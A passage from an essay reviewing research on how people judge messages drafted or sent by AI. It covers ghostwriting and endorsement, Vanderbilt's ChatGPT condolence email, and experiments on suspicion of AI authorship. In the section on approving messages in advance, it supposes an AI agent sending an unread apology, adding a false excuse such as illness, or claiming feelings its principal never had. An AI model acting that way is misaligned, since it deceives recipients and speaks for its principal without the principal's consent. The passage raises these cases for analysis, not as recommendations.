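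The gap between letters and factual texts did not grow significantly as AI's share increased. That is awkward for a simple effort account, on which a letter written 90% by AI should suffer much more, relative to a set of instructions, than one written 10% by AI. Some readers evidently thought that AI had no place in such writing at all. One wrote that using it "even just a little" for an apology letter made them question the apology. (The researchers had classed the apology as persuasion, alongside a political speech, so the figures for letters leave it out.)

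Readers also explained their ratings, and Nakano and colleagues sorted 929 of these comments into themes. About 103 complained of laziness or a lack of personal effort, and 77 of those were about texts with a stated AI share of at least half. Only 10 of the 103 concerned letters, fewer than for any other kind of writing. Comments on letters more often said that the text had lost its sincerity (22) or that AI was out of place (29). Readers of a letter may notice the missing effort mainly as a sign of how the author feels, which fits the second of Claessens and colleagues' two reasons. Or they may find it more natural to call a letter insincere than lazy.

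### When using AI looks like trying hard

Most of the 26 people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) regarded other people's use of AI as a genuine effort to build or keep a relationship. The interviewees were aged 19 to 30 and had asked AI for advice about communicating with others. Wan and Hwang call this *AI-guided communication*. The AI helps someone interpret a situation and decide what to say, but the person writes or speaks the words. One woman, Kelly, nearly cried when she found out that her mother had consulted AI about how to talk to her, because her mother "was working so hard to get closer to me".

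A few interviewees disagreed. Phoebe said that people who used AI with her seemed to be taking a shortcut, and Maggie called it perfunctory, although both had used AI for the same purpose.

This group may have been unusually generous. All of them used AI in this way, and Cardon and Coman's participants were lenient about their own use. Nakano and colleagues found that readers who rated their own AI skills more highly tended to penalise authors less. Of Wan and Hwang's 26 interviewees, 21 were Chinese, and no one has checked whether people elsewhere would answer similarly. But the interviewees knew from experience that this kind of AI use can take time. Many turned to AI only when they had run out of other ideas, and they typically worked through the situation with it before asking what to do.

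Wan and Hwang suggest that people see using AI as a shortcut when it writes the words and as effort when it helps someone think. Their interviewees' habits support this, since they generally disliked using AI's wording with friends and partners and preferred to take an idea and rephrase it. The best-case test by Claessens and colleagues is evidence against the suggestion, because participants thought less of a person who used AI only for ideas and feedback.

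The two results may differ because recipients measure effort against what they think the person would have done without AI. Kelly's mother might have carried on as before, so consulting AI looked like an extra effort. A groom without ChatGPT would have had to write his vows himself, so even asking it for ideas replaces some of the work his partner expected. If so, the same chatbot conversation could raise or lower a recipient's opinion of the person. Neither study tested this, and the differences in country, method and familiarity with AI could also explain the results.

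### Making the effort visible

If people object to a lack of effort, senders might do better by showing the effort they made elsewhere, such as an hour spent deciding what to say. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which people's opinion of a piece of work depended on how much effort they thought it had taken, and people valued a service more once they could see the work behind it.

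Research on creative work offers some support for this. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 70 university students about works made by people and by AI. Videos of the process and records of the time spent had the most influence on how authentic and valuable a work seemed, and such cues also improved opinions of AI-generated works. The cues did not make the two equally valued, since 72.9% of the students said they would pay more for work made by a person. A message also differs from a picture for sale, because its recipient wants the effort to have been made for her.

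Khadpe and colleagues propose testing designs that show recipients when a sender struggled to find the right words or spent a long time on a reply. Wei and colleagues suggest an interface that shows how friends engaged with the technology, or a note explaining that a friend used AI because they weren't confident in their own recommendation.

The existing evidence is mixed on whether visible hard work would help. Some of Cardon and Coman's participants saw the prompt that the supervisor had given the AI, but no more than 52% of participants called the supervisor sincere for any heavily assisted version. This is a poor test, because a short prompt mostly shows how little the supervisor wrote. Claessens and colleagues came closer with people who finished the task themselves, and the penalty remained. Kelly, however, seems to have known something about her mother's conversations with the AI,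 and it was her mother's hard work that moved her.

A display of effort, like Spence's signals, also has to be hard to fake. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) describes a messaging system called Message Builder that required people to write longer and longer messages as a sign of care. The rising character counts could feel like a burden, and people can meet them without putting thought into the message. An AI agent can meet them in seconds, and could also write that its principal had spent all evening searching for the right words. A record of time spent would be more convincing if it came from the messaging service rather than the sender, but a person can leave a draft open while doing something else.

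### When the agent writes and sends alone

The closest evidence about agent-sent messages comes from Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*. They interviewed 32 social media users about hypothetical AI "clones" that would act for a person online. One clone would keep up with friends by liking and commenting on their posts, and another would introduce its owner to new contacts. Fourteen interviewees responded as owners of the clones. The other eighteen, who were friends of six of those owners, responded as recipients and also chatted for five minutes with a clone based on their friend's messages.

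Ten of the fourteen owners liked the idea of delegating these tasks. One wanted to support his friends without constantly checking for new posts. Six of the eighteen recipients said they would be displeased if a friend delegated them. One said it could affect whether they wanted to continue the relationship. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues attribute this to a lack of reciprocity, because the clone saves its owner effort while the friend still has to read and reply. More frequent contact could therefore harm the friendship. The recipients had a real friend in mind, which is better evidence than reactions to an invented one, but they were still predicting how they would feel about a service that did not exist.

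Someone who learns that a friend used a chatbot to write to her can still assume that the friend thought of her, typed a request and read the result. When an agent writes and sends messages on its own, the sender's remaining effort is mainly in setting it up. If the sender spends two hours configuring an agent that then writes to 240 people, that comes to 30 seconds per person. Because the sender didn't spend that time thinking about anyone in particular, a friend who received one of the messages could hardly see it as a special effort for her.

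A lack of effort probably doesn't matter in a meeting reminder, since few people expect a colleague to work hard on one. Recipients may prefer a prompt agent to a forgetful colleague, provided the agent doesn't also send them much more to read.

A principal can also make an effort outside the message. If an agent emails the principal's friend in hospital to ask about visiting hours, and he arrives that afternoon with a book she wanted, she can see what he did for her, and the email was only part of the arrangements. If the agent sends her an encouraging letter and he stays at home, the letter is all she gets from him. He may have spent the time he saved worrying about her, but she can't know that.

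## Ghostwriting and when another's words count as one's own

Long before AI, people sent each other words they hadn't written. Alexander Hamilton ghostwrote George Washington's Farewell Address (Świątczak-Wasilewska, *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, 2024), yet few people would say the address wasn't Washington's. The usual explanation is *endorsement*, by which a person makes another's words their own, normally by reading and approving them. A supervisor who puts very little effort into a congratulatory email can still endorse every line of it. But someone whose AI agent sends emails they haven't read hasn't approved them, so to decide whether those emails count as their own, we need to know exactly what made the address Washington's.

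### Who reads the text and who answers for it

| Practice | What the audience expects | Who reads the text before it goes out | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech by a speechwriter | That an important speaker probably had help | The speaker, who also has to say it aloud | The speaker |
| Letter drafted by a secretary | That the signer has read it, whoever drafted it | The signer | The signer |
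| Greeting card | That a card company wrote the verse | The sender, when choosing the card | The sender, for the choice |
| Love letter written by a friend | That the lover found the words | The friend and the lover | The lover |
| Letter marked "dictated but not read" | That the signer spoke the words but didn't check the typing | Often only the typist | The signer |

Speechwriters have thought hardest about when another's words count as one's own, perhaps because critics have accused them of deception for decades. *The Speechwriter's Code of Ethics*, from the Professional Speechwriters Association, describes the trade as "ethically fraught". Świątczak-Wasilewska surveyed 20 speechwriters, 12 of whom wrote for governments. One, who writes for a Swedish prime minister, said that he spends hours in conversation before drafting and that the prime minister tells him when he gets something wrong.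 Another, who writes for the head of Cambridge University, said, "No speech should ever be delivered that the speaker does not entirely endorse".

These are people defending their own profession, and nobody asked the speakers or their audiences. The process also doesn't always work well. A writer for the Canadian government complained that edits made during approval often remove the speaker's authenticity.

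Speeches at least come with a check, because the speaker has to say the words. The media blogger Dan Kennedy made this point about four US Senate candidates who had op-eds in the *Boston Globe*, writing that a candidate might never even see a ghostwritten op-ed. The passage appears in the Professional Speechwriters Association's *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting?* An op-ed that the candidate never saw would be very close to a message sent by an AI agent.

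Love letters written by a friend involve more concealment. Friends have long helped with romantic messages, and the philosopher Ellie Anderson has described women turning to their friends to decode men's "scarce words" and craft replies. The man who gets such a reply normally doesn't know that her friends helped write it, but the woman has read it and decided it is good enough to send.

"Dictated but not read" is the closest thing to an established label for a message its sender hasn't read. A doctor dictates a report, someone transcribes it, and it goes to another doctor or into the patient's file. The doctor may review the text several days later or never, according to the Canadian Medical Protective Association's *Dictated but not read* (2016). Medical Economics' *Dictated not read* advises against the practice because a typist's slip, such as leaving out a "not", can reverse the meaning.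 Outside medicine, recipients may find the phrase rude.

A disclaimer about transcription errors warns the reader but doesn't excuse the doctor. After some providers began adding these disclaimers, a Medicare contractor issued guidance that providers are responsible for their records, according to the law firm Horty Springer. Chigudu and Groenewald (2026) give doctors similar advice about signatures in *Caveat subscriptor*. Legally, a doctor's signature signals that they have personally reviewed and authorised the content, and whoever signs a harmful prescription is liable for it, even if a junior colleague wrote it.

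A doctor can therefore be responsible for words that they never endorsed. People easily confuse responsibility with endorsement. When a principal announces that he takes full responsibility for whatever his agent sends, he usefully tells us whom to blame, but the agent's emails still aren't evidence of what he thinks. Unlike the doctor, who at least chose the words, he neither dictated nor read them.

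### The argument from endorsement

The case for ghostwriting, as its defenders usually make it, has roughly these premises:

1. People can mean words that someone else chose.
2. A speaker who understands the words, approves them and stands behind them does mean them.
3. The audience knows, or ought to know, that the speaker may have had help.
4. The audience wants the speaker's position, and the speaker doesn't owe them the work of finding the words.

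If all four hold, the speaker has made the words their own and hasn't deceived anyone.

People can mean words they didn't choose, as they do when they sign a contract that a lawyer drafted. Ernest Bormann, the best-known critic of ghostwriting, argued in 1961 that listeners can't take a ghostwritten speech as representative of the speaker's "honest, independent ability and achievement". He was right, because someone can mean every word of a witty speech without being witty. Most of the speechwriters in Świątczak-Wasilewska's survey rejected the charge, and two called it "ridiculous" and "stupid", but those words barely address his argument. A better answer is that voters mainly want to know what a prime minister will do, and they can learn that from a ghostwritten speech. This answer is weaker when the audience is trying to judge ability, as an employer does with a cover letter.

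To approve a text, the speaker must have read it closely enough that they would have changed it if it were wrong. Some of the surveyed speechwriters accepted this, and saw an ethical problem when speaker and writer collaborate too little.

Recipients may also care whether the sender read the message. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* draws on interviews with 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, about using AI for tasks such as marking quizzes and giving feedback on essays. The participants treated a disclosure of AI use as information about whether the teacher had reviewed the work. The study was small and included only one student, but it is some evidence that when people learn AI helped with something, they wonder whether anyone checked it.

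For *What Do Blog Readers Think?*, Gallicano, Cho and Bivins surveyed 1,518 Americans who read the blogs of companies, politicians or nonprofits. They asked whether it was common for someone other than the named author to write the posts, and whether this was acceptable if the named author supplied the ideas and approved the text. They also asked about replies to readers' comments.

| Type of blog | Ghostwritten posts are common | Ghostwritten posts are acceptable | Ghostwritten replies are common | Ghostwritten replies are acceptable |
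|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 57% | 40% | 64% | 40% |
| Politician | 52% | 34% | 65% | 37% |
| Nonprofit | 34% | 36% | 53% | 36% |

Gallicano and her co-authors concluded that undisclosed ghostwriting of posts is ethical for companies and politicians, because most readers expect it and so aren't deceived, but unethical for nonprofits. A majority seems an odd threshold, since readers who took the byline at face value are still deceived. The answers about acceptability do more damage to the argument from endorsement. The question specified that the author had provided the ideas and approved the result, which is about as much endorsement as a busy executive ever gives, yet no more than 40% of readers in any group found the ghostwriting acceptable.

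Public relations practitioners are much more accepting of the arrangement. Gallicano, Brett and Hopp (2013), in *Is Ghost Blogging Like Speechwriting?*, found that 71% of 291 practitioners supported undisclosed ghost blogging on the same conditions. Employees fall in between. The University of Florida's *Employee Perceptions of CEO Ghost Posting* reports that they generally expected chief executives to have help with social media. They accepted this help when the company clearly disclosed it, but were less tolerant when the company didn't. Those who knew that their own chief executive used a ghostwriter thought the executive's leadership less authentic.

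So most people who supply ghostwriting find endorsement persuasive, but only a minority of those who read it do. No one in these surveys judged posts the named author had never seen, though readers are unlikely to like those more. The surveys also concern public figures with staff, and someone who gets a letter from a cousin has much less reason to suspect a ghostwriter.

### When finding the words is part of the act

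The premise that speakers don't owe their audience the work of choosing their own words is plausible for a budget speech, but much less so for thanks, condolences and love letters. Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, argues that the act of writing such messages is part of how they console, thank or woo. Writing a thank-you note is itself an act of appreciation, so a person who has someone else write it leaves out some of the appreciation.

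Weirich doesn't think the problem is specific to AI. If a teenager gets his mother to write his apology, or a university pays a freelancer to express sympathy for its students, the recipients could reasonably be disappointed. The mother and the freelancer are both outside the relationship. Weirich also imagines someone who writes a love letter, breaks up with the recipient and later sends the same letter to a new partner. He wrote every word himself and may mean all of it, but he wasn't thinking of the new partner when he wrote it. If we object to this letter, then authorship and approval together aren't always enough.

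Not every vow requires people to find their own words, though. Couples who use the traditional marriage service say words written by others, and nobody thinks they are less married. When a couple agree to write their own vows, each of them becomes responsible for finding the words.

An apology falls somewhere between a traditional vow and a love letter. If a friend drafts one, and the offender reads it, recognises what he did and agrees that he shouldn't have done it, he has done the essential part of apologising. The victim may well hold it against him that he didn't try to work this out for himself, and the apology is poorer for it, but it is still an apology. Weirich allows that asking for help may even be an act of care, if someone feels unable to say what the other person deserves to hear.

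People who use AI in their relationships also argue about whether another's words count as their own. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected 131 posts, videos and articles about using AI to write or interpret romantic messages. They distinguish *feeling labor*, the inner work of having an emotion, from *articulation labor*, the work of putting it into language that a partner can receive. Someone else can help word an apology but can't feel remorse on the sender's behalf.

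Many users in the collection relied on this distinction to defend themselves. They said they knew they were sorry and only needed a way to say it that didn't sound defensive. One compared using AI to picking out a nice greeting card. Others rejected the distinction and thought an apology you need AI to write isn't really from you. Partners who found out were often the angriest, and one asked why the sender couldn't have put even a little soul into the message. A few took it well. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but decided it showed he cared.

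Negative reactions far outnumbered positive ones in Wang and Luppi's collection, but this doesn't show how common either is. They used search terms such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which tend to turn up people with a grievance. Only 26 of the 131 items were accounts by recipients, while 62 were by users.

The sender and the recipient can both have a point about whether a ghostwritten message counts as the sender's own words, because they know different things. A man who asks ChatGPT for help with an apology knows whether he is sorry and can compare the draft with what he feels. His girlfriend has only the draft, which he could have got without being sorry. The comparison with a greeting card fails because she can see that a company printed the verse, so she looks for his feelings in the choice of card and whatever he wrote underneath.

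The distinction between feeling and articulation also blurs in practice. One user couldn't tell whether she was angry or just hurt until ChatGPT replied with a question. Wang and Luppi accept that if this happens often, the two are better seen as a spectrum than as separate kinds of work. The feeling can still be hers, just as it would be if a good friend's question had helped her recognize it.

Nearly all of this concerns AI-assisted messages. People can defend those by saying "The feeling is mine, only the wording isn't", as long as they had the feeling when the message was sent. Someone whose AI agent sent a message without their knowledge may not have had it.

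### Vanderbilt's message of condolence

A real case shows how far endorsement can protect a sender. On 16 February 2023, the Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed the college community about a shooting at Michigan State University that had killed three students and injured five others. Two of the office's deans, Nicole Joseph and Hasina Mohyuddin, signed the email with a graduate student. According to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023), small print at the bottom read "(Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023)".

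The email that Vanderbilt's Peabody EDI Office wrote using ChatGPT after the Michigan State shooting was mostly about inclusiveness. CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting* quotes a sentence on the need "to promote a culture of respect and understanding", which community members found generic. In The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023), student journalists pointed out that the body of the email used the word "Peabody" once and no other term specific to Vanderbilt. The email also referred to several recent shootings in Michigan, though there had been only one.

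The people whom the Hustler interviewed objected to different things:

- Bethanie Stauffer, a recent graduate, saw "a sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself".
- Samuel Lu, a Peabody student, found it hard to take the message seriously when the sender hadn't taken the time to put genuine thoughts and feelings into words.
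- Jackson Davis, also at Peabody, thought it typical of the empty statements that universities put out anyway, and called it "a mask-off moment".
- Joseph Sexton, another Peabody student, considered it wrong "whether ChatGPT provided a single word or the entire spiel". He added that such a vague citation would lose marks in any class he had taken.

Joseph apologised the next evening. Her explanation began, "While we believe in the message of inclusivity expressed in the email", and went on to say that using ChatGPT in a time of sorrow contradicted the college's values. She was making the argument from endorsement, then admitting that endorsement wasn't enough. She stood behind the content, had signed it and had disclosed where the words came from, but still thought she owed people an apology. A university spokesperson told the Hustler that Vanderbilt does not use AI to generate messages.

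Weirich doubts there was much to apologise for. She points out that an administrator normally drafts such a letter by looking at similar ones, and colleagues then edit it lightly. That isn't so different from what ChatGPT does, and Davis would presumably dislike both versions. But Weirich also finds nothing objectionable in the wording, which seems too generous given the mistake about the number of shootings. Whether the signers didn't read the email carefully or read it and didn't notice the mistake, they endorsed a general message about inclusivity without paying much attention to the event it was about.

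We can't tell from this case how much of the anger was about AI, since the email was also bland, inaccurate and oddly focused for a message about three deaths. The Hustler also quoted only a handful of people, who had strong views. Still, Lu and Stauffer both complained that the senders hadn't done their own thinking, and an accurate email from ChatGPT wouldn't have satisfied them.

Camilla Benbow, the dean of the college, hadn't signed the email. She explained that it had skipped the usual layers of review and that her office hadn't seen it before it went out. She still treated it as a communication from her administration and was "deeply troubled" that it had "missed the crucial need for personal connection and empathy". Joseph and Mohyuddin stepped back from their roles on 18 February and returned on 11 April, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI deans Nicole Joseph Hasina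 Mohyuddin reinstated after utilizing ChatGPT* (2023). Benbow had to answer for a message she hadn't written, read or known about before it was sent, and a principal whose agent sends something regrettable will have to do the same.

### Approving a message in advance

A principal who hasn't read a message can't have approved its text, but he may have approved a rule under which the agent sent it. The more the rule decided in advance, the more that approval counts. Someone who reads a draft can check that it is true and decide whether to say it to this person now. A rule can settle those questions in advance only if the answers don't depend on anything the principal will learn later.

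People would agree to many statements they have never made, and we don't usually count those as things they have said. So a message an agent sends doesn't usually become the principal's own just because he would have approved it. One American speechwriter told Świątczak-Wasilewska that the job is to write what the boss would write with the time and inclination, but speechwriters use this to produce a draft, which the boss then reads. An agent that predicted its principal perfectly would save him from embarrassment, but it wouldn't have given him a chance to reject the message.

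No one has tested how recipients judge endorsement by general instruction, so examples have to do the work here. Suppose Anna tells her agent to accept any meeting that her team proposes for a free afternoon. A colleague suggests Tuesday at three, and the agent replies that Tuesday at three is fine. If Anna had read the reply, she would have had almost nothing left to decide. Her rule and her calendar had settled it, and the colleague can treat the confirmation as hers, just as he would if an assistant had sent it. (Whether it binds her is a separate question about what she authorised.)

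Anna endorses only what the rule covers. If her calendar is out of date, the reply will be wrong, and she didn't approve that mistake, just as the doctor didn't approve the missing "not". The agent might also make a claim about her feelings, such as that she can't wait to see the new designs, when she may not know there are any. An agent can add such pleasantries without effort, so even a routine confirmation can easily contain a sentence that nobody has endorsed.

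Suppose that Anna tells the agent to wish her old friend Ruth a happy birthday every 4 March. She chose both Ruth and the greeting, so the first message is hardly different from one she wrote and scheduled the night before. By the sixth year she may have forgotten the instruction. If she still wishes Ruth well, the greeting truthfully expresses that wish. But people also value a birthday message because it means that somebody remembered, and this year Anna didn't. Like the man with the recycled love letter, she is relying on work she did in the past, although unlike him she did it for the person who receives the message.

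The instruction can also become outdated. If Ruth's husband died on 3 March, the agent might still send a cheerful greeting that Anna would have stopped if she had seen it. The agent could avoid most of these problems by asking Anna each year whether to send the message. Answering would take her about ten seconds, and the greeting would again count as her own.

Apologies are the hardest case. Suppose Anna has ignored a client's calls for a week, and he sends her an angry email. Her agent has instructions to keep clients happy, so it writes him a gracious apology, which Anna never sees. She doesn't know that he is angry and may not realise that she ignored him. An apology acknowledges a particular wrong, and she hasn't acknowledged anything. Instructing the agent to apologise whenever someone is upset wouldn't help, because it would then express regret whether or not she had done anything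 wrong. The client has received something closer to the announcement a railway plays when a train is late. That may be enough if he only wanted an answer. But if he thanks her for her honesty, he is thanking her for an admission she never made.

Anna could later find the apology and decide that she agrees with it. The words would be hers from then on, but the client wouldn't know unless she told him, and then she might as well apologise herself.

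If she had told the agent to apologise to this client for ignoring his calls, and had left only the wording to it, the apology would still have been mostly hers. She would have identified what she did wrong and whom she had wronged, and she would have accepted the blame. But the agent might have added a false excuse, such as that she was ill that week, and the client would have received it in her name without her knowing.

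## What recipients assume when no one mentions AI

The client who got an apology from Anna's agent would probably have assumed that she wrote it. Most experiments can't show whether recipients assume this, because the researchers mention AI themselves, usually with a label. Zhu and Molnar said nothing about AI to some of their participants, who then judged the sender as if they were certain a person had written the message.

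### One email, four explanations

In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 adults in the United States to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the scenario, Alex was a close friend saying thank you, a colleague giving feedback on a marketing project, or a stranger applying for a job as a nanny or a data analyst. ChatGPT had written all the emails, each about 230 words long. The recruitment notice and the instructions didn't mention AI.

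After participants read the email, Zhu and Molnar told one group that Alex had written it word by word, and another that Alex had generated all of it with a chatbot and changed nothing. They told a third group that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing about AI, as is usual with real email. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness.

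Zhu and Molnar rescaled the ratings so that 0 is the average for each scenario. The last column gives the size of each difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex | Difference from the group told that Alex wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 | – |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 | 0.07 higher (not significant) |
| Alex or AI could have written it | 0.13 | 0.43 lower |
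| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 | 1.69 lower |

A difference of 1.69 is very large. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of people who thought Alex wrote the email would rate Alex above the average rating from those who knew AI wrote it. Yet participants who heard nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as those who knew Alex had written the whole email.

The researchers repeated the experiment seven months later with another 654 US adults and got the same result. As Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, the new scenarios included texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, a dating profile and a social media post about an internship. Participants who heard nothing about AI assumed the sender had put in as much mental effort as someone known to have written the message. Those who knew AI had written it thought the sender had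 made less effort and that the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. These two beliefs fully accounted for their lower opinion of the sender.

People who often used AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. Molnar adds, in an article about the experiments for The Conversation, that people who used AI at least every other day penalised the sender slightly less when they knew AI had written the message. When they didn't know, they assumed a person had written it, as people who never used AI did.

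The emails were imaginary, and survey participants have little reason to question a scenario in which Alex sent one. Both experiments took place before Meta and OpenAI offered personal agents to the public, so recipients may be warier now. In the AI version, Alex sent the email unchanged, but participants didn't learn whether Alex had read it first, so some may have imagined a careful check and others none.

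### Averaging two impressions

Zhu and Molnar compared these ratings with a simple model of how someone might judge a sender when unsure who wrote the message. She takes the impression she would have if she knew the sender wrote it (H) and the impression she would have if she knew AI did (A). She then averages them, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. If p is the probability that AI wrote the message:

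impression = (1 − p) × H + p × A

Suppose a recipient would rate a sender 6 out of 7 for a message he wrote himself and 3 for one that AI wrote. If she thinks there is a one in three chance that AI wrote this message, her rating should be ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 3 = 5.

The model can also be run backwards, to estimate from people's ratings how likely they thought AI was:

p = (H − impression) ÷ (H − A)

For the group told it could be either, this is (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94), or 19.4% with Zhu and Molnar's unrounded figures. So participants rated Alex as if they thought a human author was about four times as likely as AI. The figure ranged from 14.3% for the cover letter to 23.8% for the nanny's application. The cover letter's low figure is odd, since Molnar says employers have begun to discount cover letters because of AI.

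For the group that heard nothing about AI, the estimated probability they assigned to AI having written the email is approximately zero. If they had thought it was even 10%, the model predicts an average impression of about 0.26, well below the 0.43 they gave. The margin of error allows a probability of roughly 6% at most.

Zhu and Molnar's explanation is that people don't think about AI unless something draws their attention to it. Neither the uninformed group nor the uncertain group knew who had written the email, but the uncertain group liked Alex significantly less. Participants also knew that other people used AI for messages. When asked, they guessed that 42% of Americans had done so at some point, and 34% of the people close to them. They just didn't apply this to Alex. (Some of the uncertain group may also have taken the warning as a hint that Alex had used AI.)

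Zhu and Molnar acknowledge that the averaging model may not describe how people judge others. A recipient might give the sender the benefit of the doubt because she thinks it worse to accuse a sincere friend than to be fooled by an insincere one. Her rating would then be higher than the model predicts, and the 19.4% would understate her suspicion.

Zhu and Molnar call the impressions "overly positive" and find them striking because 46% of their participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But that figure doesn't measure the share of messages that involved AI. If 100 people each sent 50 messages, and 46 of them had AI write one message each, AI would have written fewer than 1% of the total.

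A more useful figure from the same survey is that participants had used AI for messages on an average of 2.25 of the previous 14 days, or 16%. Even if AI wrote everything they sent on those days, it would have written only about 16% of their messages, assuming they sent roughly the same number every day and AI users sent no more than anyone else. The real share was probably much lower, especially for messages that AI wrote from start to finish. So the uncertain group, at 19.4%, doesn't look naive. The uninformed group was wrong to ignore AI, but its error was perhaps small in 2024.

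Agents could quickly increase the share of messages that AI writes. Someone who used to ask a chatbot for help every two weeks might let an agent answer most of his email. He would still count as one AI user, but AI would go from writing almost none of his messages to writing most of them.

### When people know that AI may be involved

Earlier experiments found much more suspicion, but in those the researchers had told participants about AI. The best known is reported in *How the Perception that Profile Text was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019). The researchers showed people ten short Airbnb host profiles, all written by the hosts themselves, and asked how far they would trust each host to keep a clean home, care about their needs and not cheat them.

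In the first study, half of the 389 participants watched a video of an invented system that wrote profiles for hosts, and they believed it had written all ten profiles. The other half believed the hosts had written them. Both groups gave the hosts an average of 66.64 out of 100. The ratings were sensitive enough to show a difference, since profiles that had done well in earlier research scored 75.4 and those that had done badly scored 57.8.

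In two further studies, participants believed that AI had written some of the profiles and the hosts had written the rest. These participants trusted a host less if they thought AI had written the profile, either because it was labeled that way or because they suspected it. Jakesch and colleagues named this the *Replicant Effect*, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

One explanation for the difference is that using the system reveals nothing about a particular host if every host on the site uses it, but readers can wonder why a host used it if only some do. Jakesch and colleagues also point to an older theory that people who have only text to judge by tend to exaggerate small cues in it. Different participants suspected the same profiles, so they apparently shared an idea of what AI writing looks like, even though AI hadn't written any of the profiles.

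The effect may not extend to every kind of judgment. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a larger experiment from 2024 in which Li and Yang labelled both human-written content and AI-generated misinformation as the work of AI. The labels had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found the content. However, participants were judging whether claims were true, which is different from deciding whether to sleep in a stranger's house.

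Inboxes now contain a mixture of human and AI writing, but Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that the Replicant Effect occurs only when recipients are thinking about that mixture.

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) paired 438 people for real text conversations about a policy issue. They randomly gave some participants "smart replies", short suggested answers that could be sent with a click. Those participants used smart replies for about 14% of their messages. Nobody could see which of their partner's messages were suggestions. Afterwards, participants guessed how often their partner had used smart replies and rated the partner.

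People found their partner more cooperative and felt closer to them the more the partner used smart replies. But people who suspected their partner of using smart replies found them less cooperative and felt less close to them, regardless of how often the partner had really done so. Participants' guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (r = 0.22), so actual use explained about 5% of the variation in guesses.

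The evidence about the effects of using smart replies is stronger than the evidence about being suspected of using them. Hohenstein and colleagues randomly assigned who got smart replies, so they could estimate the effect of using them, but they couldn't randomly assign suspicion. A partner who gave curt, evasive answers might have seemed both uncooperative and automated, in which case the suspicion didn't cause the low rating.

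The benefit of smart replies probably came from their cheerful wording. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues found that conversations were more negative in tone when they supplied negative suggestions than when they supplied positive ones. Most of the difference disappeared when they excluded the suggested replies from the analysis. All of this evidence concerns AI-assisted messages, since a person chose every reply. An agent that writes warmly could bring its principal the same benefit, at least until the recipient starts to wonder whether a person wrote the messages.

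### Suspicion of people who write their own messages

The averaging model shows how suspicion can hurt an honest writer. The recipient who would give 6 to a message the sender wrote and 3 to one from AI, and who thinks the chance of AI is one in three, gives 5 when she can't tell who wrote the message. Someone who wrote his own message therefore loses a point, and someone who used AI gains two. If AI never occurs to her, she gives both of them 6. The honest writer then loses nothing directly, although Dolan quotes Molnar's concern that people who don't use AI will look less articulate than those who secretly do.

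Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman measured such suspicion in three experiments with 940 participants (*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, 2024). Each participant read four press releases, supposedly by freelance writers, and judged whether AI had written them. People had written all of them, but the researchers had made half sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences and rarer words. For example, they changed "Meet friendly villagers" to "Encounter affable villagers".

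Participants judged between 35% and 42% of the press releases to be AI-generated, depending on the group of freelancers. They put their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at around 75 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the press release, and at about 40 when they were sure AI had.

These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary life, because the researchers had told participants that the freelancers might have used AI. We also can't attribute the whole drop in hiring to suspicion, because some readers may have disliked a press release first and then blamed AI for it.

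Kadoma and colleagues also used names and photographs to test whether people suspect some groups of using AI more than others. Participants suspected men more than women (42% against 35%), but there was no significant difference between Black and white freelancers. They also suspected freelancers with East Asian names more than white Americans (again 42% against 35%), though this difference was no longer significant after controlling for writing style. Suspicion was associated with a similar drop in ratings in every group.

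Lev-Ari's British participants took longer words as a sign of a more heartfelt apology. But wordiness also makes people think of AI, so a sincere writer who uses "exceedingly" to show how sorry he is may now sound like a chatbot to some readers.

False suspicion also occurs outside experiments. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, used a language model to search 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with a crisis helpline in India, where trained human counsellors answer without AI. They found 1,157 conversations (1.5%) in which the client suspected that the counsellor was an AI. The monthly share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. These figures include only clients who voiced their suspicion.

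The suspicion tended to follow certain behaviour by the counsellor:

- not directly answering a question (231 cases)
- repetitive replies (188)
- impersonal replies (161)
- slow replies (110)

Shah and colleagues point out that a counsellor handling several chats at once or following a safety script may do all of these things. Some clients may also have been reacting to the automated messages that open many conversations, and the researchers can't rule out that a few counsellors secretly used AI.

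In 975 cases the counsellor reassured the client, with lines such as "I assure you; this is not ai!" A little over half of those clients became less suspicious, and about another quarter moved on. When counsellors changed the subject, about half of the clients kept pressing, grew frustrated or left. Reassurance seems worth offering, though counsellors didn't choose between the two responses at random. It is also weak evidence that the counsellor is human, because an AI system could have typed the same sentence.

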